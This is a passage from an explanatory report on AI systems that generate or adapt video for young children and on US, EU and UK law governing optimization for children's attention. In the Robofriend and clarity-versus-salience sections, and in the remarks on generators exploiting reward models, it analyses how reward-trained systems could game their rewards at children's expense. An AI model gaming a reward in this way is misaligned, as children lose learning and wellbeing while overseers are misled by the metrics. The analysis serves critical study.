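With autoplay, children stayed on the tablet significantly longer after their planned videos ended, and parents had to step in more often. Children answered Coco 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the other versions, and were less likely to move on by themselves to what they had planned. In a survey afterward, 71 percent of parents preferred the app without the extra videos, and none preferred it with them. The lock-out didn't shorten viewing compared with the neutral version, and one boy left the app and opened YouTube.

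The families were mostly white and well off, and three weeks is too short to reveal habits. But each child was compared with herself, so differences between families can't explain the result. The autoplay was milder than on many services, which fill the whole screen with the next video.

Here, children watched longer when stopping was harder. A company that judged the three versions by minutes watched would have chosen autoplay, because it kept children watching past the point where they had planned to stop. Stopping can also distinguish two series with the same watch time. If children watch each for 20 minutes on average, but stop by themselves at the planned end in 80 of 100 sessions with the first and 45 of 100 with the second, the time they spend on the second is less likely to be time that anyone chose to spend.

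### Measuring an ending without causing a scene

A system can find out whether a child can stop by letting the family set an end point, finishing the story there, starting nothing new, and recording what she does next. It doesn't need to interrupt her viewing. Hiniker and colleagues logged how long the tablet stayed in use after the planned videos ended and which apps the child opened. The record should exclude sessions ended by a dead battery or lost connection, since children accept those endings more easily. It also makes sense to compare a child's behavior with her own at the same time of day, because stopping for breakfast and stopping for bed are different tasks.

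If a father pulls the tablet out of his daughter's hands and switches it off, the log alone can make it look as if she stopped within a second. Hiniker's team could detect such moments only because the tablet recorded three minutes of sound around each ending. The parents had consented, the screen showed a red dot, and any recording could be deleted. A commercial service could avoid using the microphone by occasionally asking the parent to tap one of three answers: she stopped by herself, she stopped when asked, or she was upset.

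Children stop watching dull videos easily, so easy stopping doesn't by itself show that a video is good. A system rewarded only for calm endings might make the last minute boring, or tell the child that the show is no longer available, as the couple from Seattle learned to do.

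## What happens when a generator is rewarded for attention

A producer who wants children to look longer has to guess why they looked away, but a learning system can just try variations, score them and make more of whatever scored well. This is called reinforcement learning, and *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of doing it. In one common version, the generator makes several videos from the same request and a reward function scores each one. Training makes the generator more likely to produce videos like those that beat the group's average. Another term in the training objective keeps the generator from drifting too far from the original model.

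Suppose four versions of a counting song hold children's attention for 20, 22, 24 and 30 seconds. The average is 24, so training pushes the generator toward the fourth version and away from the first two. This happens whether the fourth version held attention longer because it was clearer or just because it was louder.

Liang and colleagues counted 13 papers on such methods for images and video in 2019 and 2020, and 91 from January 2024 to July 2025. Two published systems each show part of the process in practice. One monitors young children but generates nothing, and the other generates videos but isn't meant for children.

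### A teddy bear that reads to daycare children

Glanz, Weksler and colleagues (2023), in *Robofriend*, describe a teddy bear one meter tall, with a tablet in its belly, a camera in its nose and a microphone. They built it at the Technion in Israel for less than $500. The bear reads a picture book to a small group, one prerecorded page at a time. After each page it takes one of five actions: praising the children, mildly telling them off, asking a question about the story, moving its head and arms, or going straight on. It learns which action to take from this reward:

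*r* = α₁·gaze − α₂·movement − α₃·noise + α₄·change in noise + rule term

Each α is a weight that sets how much its part counts. Glanz and colleagues don't give the values they used.

| Part | What the bear measures | What the designers take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | How directly each detected face points at the bear, averaged over the faces | Attention to the story |
| Movement | How far each face moves between camera frames, added up | Restlessness |
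| Noise | Average sound level | Children talking to each other instead of listening |
| Change in noise | How fast the sound level is rising or falling | The effect of the bear's last action |
| Rule term | Whether the bear's actions follow set rules | Acceptable behavior by the bear |

A child's gaze score is the cosine of the horizontal angle between her gaze and the camera, so she scores 1 if she faces the bear and 0.5 if she looks 60 degrees to either side. Under the rules, the bear must ask at least one question and wave at least once during the story, but it must not do either twice in a row.

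The formula has some odd consequences. With the plus sign as printed, growing noise raises the reward even though noise itself lowers it, which may be a slip. The gaze average also includes only the faces that the camera finds. If four children face the bear and a fifth is looking 60 degrees away, the average is 0.9. If the fifth child gets bored and leaves, it rises to 1. Her fidgeting stops counting too, so the bear scores higher for having lost a listener. (The software does count faces, but the count isn't part of the reward.)

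### Four children who talk about the story

Suppose all the weights are 1 and each measurement ranges from 0 to 1. Four children sit quietly through one page. Then the bear asks where the rabbit is hiding. Two children point at the hat, the other two turn to each other to argue that the hat is too small, and the talk continues into the next page.

| | Sitting quietly | Talking about the rabbit |
|---|---|---|
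| Gaze | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Movement | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Change in noise | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Reward before the rule term | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The reward falls by more than four-fifths on the page where the children are clearly following the story. The bear pauses after a question but doesn't interpret the answer, so it can't distinguish an argument about the rabbit from an argument about whose turn it is to sit in front. If most questions lowered the reward this way, the bear would learn to ask the one question the rules require and few others.

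It might also learn to scold. Glanz and colleagues want to rule out behavior such as constant negative feedback, but none of the four rules they list forbids it. The bear could say "please be quiet" after nearly every page and still follow the rules, as long as it asked one question and waved once.

The reward penalizes much of the interaction that the researchers built the robot bear to study. Earlier research had linked interactive storytelling to better language and cognitive abilities in children aged four to six than storytelling on a screen, and the researchers wanted to know whether a robot could have the same effect.

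Other researchers have measured engagement and learning separately. *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* compared an expressive storytelling robot with a flat one. Children who heard the expressive robot looked more concentrated and stuck closer to its story when they retold it. Among children who answered the robot's questions, those with the expressive robot were also more likely to identify the words it was teaching. So a livelier delivery can improve both engagement and learning.

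Glanz and colleagues mention a preliminary evaluation at a daycare center but report no results with children, and nobody appears to have published a later trial. The rabbit example is therefore inferred from the formula rather than from the bear's observed behavior. They also took precautions that a commercial service might not. The bear stores no images, and a teacher could choose its actions during the first sessions so that it learned from her choices before acting on its own.

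The bear also has little power because it can't change the story. Producers using the distractor tests at *Sesame Street* and Moonbug could change more of what children saw, though people did the editing.

### Video ads made to order

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has built a system that changes the video itself. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system makes personalized ads for a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

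The system first turns every video into two sets of codes: content codes for its subjects and topics, and creative codes for its style, rhythm and atmosphere. In tests, each set was a sequence of four numbers, each with 8,192 possible values. A recommendation model then uses a person's profile and history to predict the codes of the video that person would respond to next. The system can pass these codes to a second model to make a new video, whereas an older system would look for the closest match in its catalog. The second model writes instructions for each shot, including camera movement and pacing. Software agents follow them to produce the pictures, then the speech and music, and finally the subtitles and effects.

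The creative codes are the part most relevant to young children because they cover much of what researchers call formal features. The system predicts these codes for each viewer, so it can show one person a slow ad and another a fast ad for the same product.

The reward has user feedback as its goal, with quality and a match to the viewer's predicted interests as constraints:

*R* = feedback − λ₁·(shortfall in match) − λ₂·(shortfall in quality)

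Feedback means signals such as clicks, likes and purchases, plus another model's estimates of how people will respond. A shortfall is how far a score falls below its minimum. If the minimum for quality is 0.7, a video that scores 0.6 has a shortfall of 0.1, and one that scores 0.8 has none. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ change during training so that repeated shortfalls bring larger penalties. Once a video clears both minimums, only feedback can raise its reward.

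In a live test, the full system earned 1.87 percent more ad revenue than a strong recommendation model that only chose from existing videos. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to generation, but the new codes alone had already raised revenue by 0.90 percent in a system that still chose from the catalog, which suggests that generation accounts for only about half of the gain. Still, about 1 percent is a lot of money on a platform of that size, and it gives other companies a reason to try generation too.

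The system predicts a viewer's interests in about a tenth of a second but takes about three minutes to make a video, so it doesn't remake an ad while someone watches it. It generates videos in the background, stores them, and shows the nearest match when it doesn't yet have the right one. Cheng and colleagues call this "nearline" and say they are working toward generation on the fly.

### Why a good predictor can fail as a target

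Neither system proves that rewarding attention would reduce what children learn. An invented model shows how it could. Suppose a video has two properties, clarity *c* and salience *s*. Neither can be negative, and because a video has only so much time and screen space, they can't add up to more than 1. Suppose also that

looking = 0.40 + 0.25*c* + 0.35*s*

learning = 0.20 + 0.60*c* − 0.20*s*

Here, looking means the share of the video a child watches, and learning means the share of a test she passes. Both properties increase looking, but only clarity increases learning.

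A studio might have a fixed house style, with *s* at 0.3 in every video. Its muddled videos have a clarity of 0.2, and its clear ones 0.6. Children look for 55.5 percent of a muddled video and score 26 percent on the test, compared with 65.5 percent and 50 percent for a clear one. Across all the studio's videos, test scores would rise linearly, by 2.4 points for every extra point of looking. This relationship would hold in repeated tests with new children and new lessons, as long as the house style stayed the same.

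The studio now gives the job to a generator that can vary both properties, and rewards it for how much children look. Looking is highest, at 0.75, when *c* = 0 and *s* = 1. According to the studio's old line, children who look that much should pass 73 percent of the test, but they pass none of it. A generator rewarded for learning would choose *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, which gives 0.65 for looking and 0.80 for learning.

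Once a video is full, training reaches the bad result through a series of small swaps. Swapping 0.1 of clarity for 0.1 of salience raises looking by one point and lowers learning by eight. Few producers would make that swap if they could see both numbers, but a system rewarded only for looking will repeat it ten times in a row.

The result depends on the numbers. If clarity raised looking more than salience did, the same reward would produce the clearest possible video. Some of the evidence on preschoolers supports that possibility, since they look less at programs they can't follow. If the two properties didn't compete for space, the generator would set both to 1, and children would pass 60 percent of the test. But the problem can arise even if salience doesn't harm learning. Shepherd and Kidd's moving backgrounds raised looking without a detectable loss of learning. If salience had no effect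 on learning, the generator would still fill the video with it, and learning would fall to 0.20 because there would be no room for clarity.

### The same session length can be worth ten or nothing

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about adults, even when a platform's operators only want its users to be happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

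In their model, a viewer has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each video, there is a chance *p* that impulse takes her to the next one before she has thought about it. They call this moreishness. There is a separate chance *q* that her thoughtful side still has something to gain from another video. Each video is worth *v* to her while that lasts, and each one costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. On average, she watches

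1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

videos, and her net gain is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches because she can't stop. Setting *v* to 2 and *W* to 1 gives these results:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Videos watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To begin with | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Better | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
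| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten videos can be worth ten to the viewer or nothing, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. If the platform makes the videos any more moreish than in the last row, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, maximizing session length always leaves the viewer with a net gain of zero. A little moreishness can be good for her if it comes with better videos. They also find that a platform can go wrong by stretching the content, for example by replacing one short instructional video with a long series when the short one would have been enough.

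The adult in this model is protected only by her thoughtful side, which can refuse to come back. A three-year-old's parents mostly make that decision for her, and from the kitchen they just see a quiet child. They may also value the half hour for their own reasons, so the family could come back every evening to a video that is worth nothing to her.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that session length is a fairly safe target when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. A small catalog of programs picked by educators might come close to meeting those conditions, but the set of all videos a generator can make will not.

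### Viewers who put up with tricks

Most platforms don't make the videos they show, so their rewards affect videos by influencing the people who make them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. A creator can spend effort on quality or on tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but viewers dislike tricks and won't watch a video if they would get more from doing something else.

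Quality and tricks therefore rise together. A creator who adds tricks has to add enough quality to keep viewers from refusing the video. In the paper's main example, the least quality that will do is

tricks/*t* − *a*

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and *a* is what a video is worth to her before anyone puts effort into it. With *a* at 1 and tricks at 6, a viewer with a tolerance of 2 gets a quality of 2. A viewer with a tolerance of 6 gets none.

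If young children tolerate tricks well, or can't refuse a video, creators have little reason to offer them quality in addition. This is an extension of the model by Immorlica and colleagues, who did not write it with children in mind. In their model, recommending whatever gets the most engagement can leave viewers worse off than recommending at random from the videos they would accept. It can even produce less engagement than recommending for quality, because creators change what they make.

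They looked for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using anger as a measure of tricks and the number of favorites as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets got more favorites, but the correlation was only 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-optimized feeds. Favorites are also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may favorite a tweet because it is angry.

Making tricks more expensive for creators may not fix this. In the model, the average quality that viewers get can fall as tricks become more expensive, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

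### Motion and views in children's videos

Salience can take over in this way only if more of it brings in more viewing. Kumar, Viswanathan and Bapna (2025) tested this for motion in *Visual Stimulus as a Driver of Popularity of Childrens’ Videos*. ISB, the Indian business school where two of them work, reports that they measured how much the picture moved in 33,964 videos from top children's channels on YouTube. Videos with more motion tended to have more views.

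That could happen because the richest studios make both the liveliest cartoons and the best-known ones, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They ran video ads on YouTube at different speeds to vary the motion, then compared how the versions did. More motion increased viewing on children's channels but not on channels for adults.

This is the best evidence that a system rewarded for children's viewing would learn to add motion. It isn't conclusive, because speeding up a video changes its pacing as well as its motion, and an ad on a children's channel may reach a parent. The researchers also didn't test what children learned from either version. Purificato, of the European Commission's research center, writes in *Inside the Frame* that the effect of sights and sounds on the popularity of children's videos is still poorly understood.

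### Changing what a child likes

The models so far treat a viewer's tastes as fixed, but a child under six is still acquiring hers, partly from what she watches. Cheng and colleagues write that user interests, content quality and feedback "co-evolve" in their system. This may matter less for an adult shopping for detergent than for a young child.

Suppose a girl watches a surprise-egg clip twice, so the system generates more of them for her. After a month, she asks for them by name. Her requests look like proof that the system identified her taste correctly, but the log can't show whether she already had that taste or developed it from watching the clips the system made.

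The strength of the incentive depends on how long a period the reward covers. A system rewarded for one video at a time isn't rewarded for making a child easier to please next month, though it may do so by accident. Robofriend learns to maximize its total reward over a whole story, so it could learn to wave on page one because that raises its reward on page six. A system rewarded for a year of viewing could gain from a video that did poorly today but left the child wanting more of something cheap to make. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, but they note that models of addiction include it by letting past consumption change what a person wants later.

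Parents, librarians and the makers of *Daniel Tiger* shape children's tastes too, and do it on purpose. But they can explain what they want to encourage, and other adults can argue with them. A view-maximizing system would push tastes in whatever direction held attention, without anyone having chosen that direction.

None of the research above measures this effect in children, so its size is unknown. A company could estimate it by giving some families a fixed catalog and others a personalized feed for a few months, then letting all the children choose from the same new set of videos.

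### Trying things out on children

A learning system has to try options with unknown effects, which engineers call exploration, and when the viewers are children, this is an experiment on them.

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates video ads at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. To collect clean data, the system makes 12 videos for each product and shows people one of them at random. A video counts only after at least 1,000 showings. Over one month, this produced a million pairs of videos to compare.

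The same procedure for a counting song would need at least 12,000 viewings, and the worst of the 12 versions would get about as many as the best. Most versions would probably be harmless. But a system that recorded only watch time couldn't detect whether one of them taught children to count wrong or left them crying at bedtime. If that version held attention well, the system would make more like it.

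The parents in Hiniker's tablet study had agreed to take part and knew what the researchers recorded. But a child who gets version nine of a counting song is in an experiment that her parents may know nothing about. The ad tests by Kumar and colleagues raise the same concern, because they varied what appeared on children's channels to see what children would watch.

Experiments on children's media aren't wrong in themselves, since every good test in this field is an experiment. Glanz and colleagues recognized the problem and limited what their bear could try. Testing new versions on a small group of children whose parents have consented, and asking questions afterward, would limit the risk further but would be much slower.

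### Can quality constraints hold?

A company could reply that nobody would reward attention alone, and that also requiring quality, as Kuaishou does, would stop the generator from filling a lesson with sparkles.

Bu and colleagues provide the best test of this reply. They trained one reward model on people's clicks and another on human judgments of quality, because an ad can get many clicks even if it has visual glitches or is clickbait. They then trained the generator on each reward alone and on a weighted sum of both, and compared its videos with those it made before this training. A score of 50 percent means no improvement.

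| Reward | Beats the starting version on expected clicks | Beats it on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

This supports the company's case, because it shows that rewarding engagement doesn't always harm everything else. Adding quality to the reward barely reduced expected clicks, and quality didn't decline even when the generator was trained on clicks alone.

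The scores come from the same two reward models that trained the generator, so they can't show whether it learned to exploit the models' mistakes. The quality model does make mistakes. On pairs of videos where three human judges all chose the same winner, it agreed with them 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The more serious problem is that these companies define quality without considering what a child learns. ByteDance's standards cover style, coherence, consistency with the product, visual harmony and "attention grabbing strength." The coherence standard might well have ruled out the horse that hatches from an egg, but a smooth, good-looking, fast clip that teaches a child nothing could meet every standard. The checklist that Cheng and colleagues used to evaluate finished ads rewards a strong hook and an absence of "dead-air segments," so the long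 pauses in which *Daniel Tiger* waits for a child to answer would lose points. In training, they also applied the quality constraint only to the agents that make the video, not to the model that picks the style and rhythm for each viewer.

In the model of clarity and salience, much depends on which constraint is chosen. The generator in the first three rows still maximizes looking.

| Constraint | Looking | Learning |
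|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound must be well made | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Salience of 0.3 at most | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Learning of 0.50 at least | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (Maximizing learning instead) | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The first constraint has no effect, because a video can rely entirely on salience and still be well made. The other two work, though neither comes close to the best result for learning. A minimum for learning is only as good as the test used to measure it, and the generator has no reason to exceed the minimum. A cap on salience works for the same reason the studio's old line held. Once the generator can't add more salience, it can only get children to look more by making the video clearer.

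A cap requires a way to measure salience in every video. Christensen, Roy and colleagues (2025) are working on part of this in *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children*. They cite a study in which 73 percent of 426 online videos watched by children under three were fast-paced, with rapid cuts, frequent camera changes or novel sights. Software that recognizes fast-paced videos could check each video before a child sees it.

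In the model, salience is a single number that the cap controls completely. Real software would measure some kinds of salience and miss others. If it counted cuts and camera changes but not squeaky voices, a generator rewarded when children look at the screen would end up making slow videos full of squeaky voices.

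## What the law allows a company to measure and optimize

The law treats recording a signal from a child and optimizing a video for that signal as separate acts. Privacy laws mostly govern recording. They set out when a company may switch on a camera or keep a log, and whose permission it needs. Rules on optimization are newer, and several of the strictest are still proposals. As of early December 2026, a company in the United States that may lawfully record how long a child watches can generally also build a system to make her watch longer. Britain and the European Union restrict such optimization more, but their rules have gaps that matter for generated video.

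### COPPA and the limit that didn't survive

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. It covers online services that are directed at children under 13 or know they have users that young. Before collecting a child's personal information, a service must notify a parent and get consent that it can verify, for example by checking the parent's ID. Since 2013, personal information has included any photo, video or audio recording that contains a child's image or voice.

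The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule under this law. It amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now also includes biometric identifiers, such as face templates and voiceprints, that software can use to recognize a person. An earlier draft also listed data derived from a face, voice or gait, which might have covered an estimate of where a child is looking, but the FTC dropped that wording. A record that someone looked at the left of the screen at second 12 therefore isn't a biometric identifier, although it becomes personal information once the company stores it with a child's name or a device number.

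The rule is looser about device logs. A service may collect a device number without asking a parent if it uses the number only to support its internal operations, which include personalizing content. It may not use the number for behavioral advertising or to build a profile of a particular child. In December 2023 the FTC proposed also barring companies that rely on this exception from using the number to encourage or prompt a child to use the service. The final rule left out that limit and a related one on push notifications, though the FTC said it was still concerned about techniques that keep children online.

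A company that logs watch time under a device number and adjusts its videos to increase that time may not need to ask a parent. The ban on profiling could be an obstacle if the company keeps a long history for each child, but much less of one if it only compares two versions of a song across thousands of tablets.

Asking a child a question is legally harder. One exception lets a service take a voice recording without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to respond to the child's request and deletes it immediately. This fits a girl who asks for the duck song. It fits less well when the service asks her how many ducks she saw and keeps her spoken answer to train the system. American law thus makes watch time easier to collect than a spoken answer, which is better evidence of comprehension. (A tap on the right number of ducks avoids the problem, since it involves no recording.)

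Two other changes affect companies that train generators. A service must let parents agree to its own use of their child's data without also agreeing to disclosure to other companies, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Companies also can't keep children's data indefinitely.

### American states and "addictive feeds"

Some states regulate the feed itself. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, will prohibit services from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. An addictive feed selects or ranks media using information about the user or their device. The prohibition takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules. California passed a similar law the same year, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025.

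Both laws were evidently written with social media in mind, since they define the feed as media that users generate or share. A feed of strangers' surprise-egg clips on a large platform qualifies, but the feed of an app that generates all its own videos may not, even if it is far more closely personalized.

Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, written to apply from January 1, 2027, comes closer to regulating what a system optimizes for. It requires companies to make sure that their use of a minor's data and the design of their service don't lead to reasonably foreseeable compulsive use. The act defines compulsive use as repeated use that seriously disrupts activities such as sleeping, eating or learning. A system that got a four-year-old to watch ten extra minutes a day probably wouldn't break that rule, but one that regularly kept her up at night might.

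### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Two of these bans could apply to a system that responds to a child's attention.

To apply the first ban, a regulator must establish that an AI system exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort the person's behavior, or have that as its objective, and it must cause significant harm to that person or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. A company can violate the ban even if it only wanted to raise looking time, because the effect is enough. In its guidelines on the bans, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a game that studies each child's behavior and uses unpredictable personalized rewards to encourage compulsive play.

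Harm will probably be the hardest part to prove. A preschooler's weak control of her attention is a vulnerability due to age, and a system that got her to stare for an hour instead of 20 minutes would arguably distort her behavior. But the experiments on fast and fantastical cartoons found small, mixed effects just after viewing and did not establish lasting harm. The act recognizes harm that accumulates over time, which helps a regulator who has evidence of it.

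The second ban prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the act defines to include a person's face or way of moving, even when nobody uses it to identify them. A regulator doesn't have to show harm. Outside work and education, the act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

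### What the EU asks of platforms

The Digital Services Act, which was in force before either proposal, requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Micro and small companies are exempt. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 to explain what this duty involves. The measures in them include changing recommendation systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, and turning off by default features that can contribute to excessive use.

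The guidelines also advise platforms to rely more on what minors explicitly say they want to see than on signals such as viewing time. This is sensible for a 14-year-old who can select "show me less of this," but a three-year-old can't use such a menu, so her parents would have to choose for her.

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them as a reference when judging whether a platform complies. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommendation system, broke the underlying law, the Digital Services Act (European Commission, 2026). A platform therefore can't assume that an objective is lawful just because it collected the data lawfully.

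But this law defines an online platform as a service that stores and spreads material supplied by its users, as YouTube does. A studio that shows only its own generated videos in its own app probably isn't one, so neither the duty nor the guidelines would apply to it.

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, has no such gap. The board of Europe's privacy regulators notes that it applies alongside the Digital Services Act (EDPB, 2025). A company needs a legal basis for using any personal data. If that basis is consent, a parent must give it for a child under an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. An ordinary gaze estimate is personal data, but it doesn't get the GDPR's special protection for biometric data, which applies only when a company uses the data to identify someone.

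### The two proposals of autumn 2026

In September and November 2026, the Commission proposed two laws aimed more directly at optimization. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties. Neither is law yet, and the European Parliament and member state governments can still change both.

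| | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | September 17 | November 11 |
| Covers | Social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots | Businesses that deal with consumers, online or offline |
| Addictive design | Design or operation intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | Features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use |
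| Main duty | Social and video-sharing platforms must avoid it | Largely, provide an off switch |
| Personalization | Recommendations off in protected access for children under 13 | No profiling-based ads to known minors |
| Fines | Up to 6% | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover when the Commission enforces |

Article 9 of the KIDS Act contains the ban in the first column. According to Galissaire, the designs it names include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, and penalties for not returning regularly. Because the ban covers designs "intended or likely" to cause excessive use, a regulator could act against a design that was likely to cause it without evidence that the company intended it. These duties apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over 18. The information on fines comes from Stanciuc (2026),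 *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*.

For young children, the draft EU KIDS Act's rules on access through a parent's account matter more than the age limit of 15 for opening an account alone, which received most of the news coverage. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that a video-sharing platform designed for younger children may give a child under 13 protected access through a parent's account if the provider first publishes a risk assessment. The child must be at least three and may use the service for at most an hour a day, with recommendations and search turned off. The paper also notes that the age limits apply to accounts, so a child who watches without one is protected only by the general design rules.

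The one-hour limit doesn't change what a system may optimize, so the system could still try to maximize how much a child looks at the screen during that hour. Turning off recommendations stops the service from choosing the next video, but it isn't clear that this would stop a generator from changing the current one.

The draft also deals almost entirely with how services are designed. Dreyer explains that assessing content has traditionally been a matter for the member states, while rules about notifications or default settings apply whatever the content is. This distinction works well enough for an ordinary video platform, where the cartoon is content and autoplay is design. But when a generator cuts a scene faster because a child glanced away, the pace is both part of the content and a way of keeping her on the service. Neither Galissaire's nor Dreyer's account of Article 9 covers this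 case.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to more companies but require less of them. Its Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly just have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

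The *Coco's Videos* experiment, in which no parent preferred autoplay, gives some support to this objection. For a three-year-old, an off switch works only if an adult knows it exists and can find it.

Other articles of the Digital Fairness Act could matter more than the switch. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit businesses from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 12 would ban profiling-based advertising to a consumer whom the business knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. But businesses wouldn't have to process extra data to find out someone's age. The maker of an app for three-year-olds could hardly claim not to know that its users are minors, but a general video service might. Neither article prevents such a service from using a child's profile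 to choose or generate videos, as opposed to ads.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. Consumer law has usually dealt with how companies get people to buy things. With this change, a regulator could treat getting someone to watch for another half hour the same way, even if the service is free. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features might then be unlawful as manipulation even if users can turn them off, and wants the text to settle the question.

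### Who objects to the proposals

In *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schmon (2026) argues that the KIDS Act would put services behind age gates, spread intrusive age checks and weaken everyone's privacy. This is a serious objection for services that adults and children share. It is a weaker objection to a rule on how an app made for toddlers may behave, because the app's intended audience is clear without checking anyone's age.

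In *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, Marsh (2026) doesn't oppose limiting children's access but considers the proposal rushed and finds significant shortcomings in the Commission's analysis of its effects. Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) raises another concern, competition with America, in its title.

SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that a committee wanted stricter rules, which would ban engagement-based recommendation algorithms for minors and stop recommendation systems from showing them content based on profiling. The full Parliament adopted a nonbinding resolution on protecting minors in November 2025 by 483 votes to 82, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025). The committee's ban would be much closer than the off switch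 to a rule about what companies may optimize.

Children's groups have been more positive. When an expert panel recommended in July that services prove they are safe before reaching children, Leanda Barrington-Leach of the children's-rights group 5Rights called it "a shift in the burden of proof" (5Rights' *EU says tech firms must prove safety before accessing children*). That shift is especially important for generated video because so little research on it exists. If a regulator has to prove harm, a company can carry on until somebody does the studies. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for them.

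### Britain's code and the UN committee

Britain's Children's Code comes closest to a rule in force against optimizing for a child's attention. The country's data-protection regulator issued it, and since September 2021 it has applied to online services that children under 18 are likely to use. The code explains how to comply with privacy law, so breaking it isn't automatically illegal, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account.

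The code tells services not to use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing or that go against official advice. This standard discusses autoplay, reward loops and other features that extend use, and says services shouldn't use personal data to give children incentives to stay. Where the evidence is unsettled, the code recommends precaution. Profiling should be off by default unless there is a compelling reason to turn it on, and a service that profiles children has to protect them from harmful effects.

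The code connects data collection to optimization more directly than COPPA does. A British company can have a parent's consent to record watch time and still be at fault for how it uses the record. But because the code works through data law, it barely applies to a company that makes every video as gripping as possible without using data about any child.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child goes further in General Comment 25 (2021), which interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child for the digital world. The Committee asks governments to outlaw the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, as well as marketing to children that relies on emotional analytics (software that infers what a person feels). In a separate passage, it asks governments to make sure automated systems aren't used to influence children's behavior or emotions, or to limit their development.

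Taken literally, that passage would rule out an adaptive lesson that calmed a frustrated child or got her to count her spoons. The committee was writing about manipulation and freedom of thought, so it presumably didn't mean to prohibit such lessons. A general comment also doesn't bind companies. It guides the countries that have joined the convention, which include every UN member except the United States.

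### A video app that watches a three-year-old's eyes

Suppose a company makes an app for three-year-olds that generates all the videos it shows. The tablet's camera records the child's face, and the app sends the footage to a server that estimates where she is looking. When she looks away from the screen, the app starts the next scene sooner and uses faster cuts, and the system learns which changes make her look back.

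**United States.** The camera records the child's image, so COPPA requires the company to get a parent's verified consent before filming starts. The company also can't require a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. Since children can watch cartoons without being filmed, the company would have trouble defending a version that refused to play with the camera covered. Once a parent has agreed, COPPA doesn't prevent the system from optimizing for the child's gaze. The New York and California feed laws probably don't apply, because the videos don't come from users. Vermont's duty of care could apply if the app led to compulsive use.

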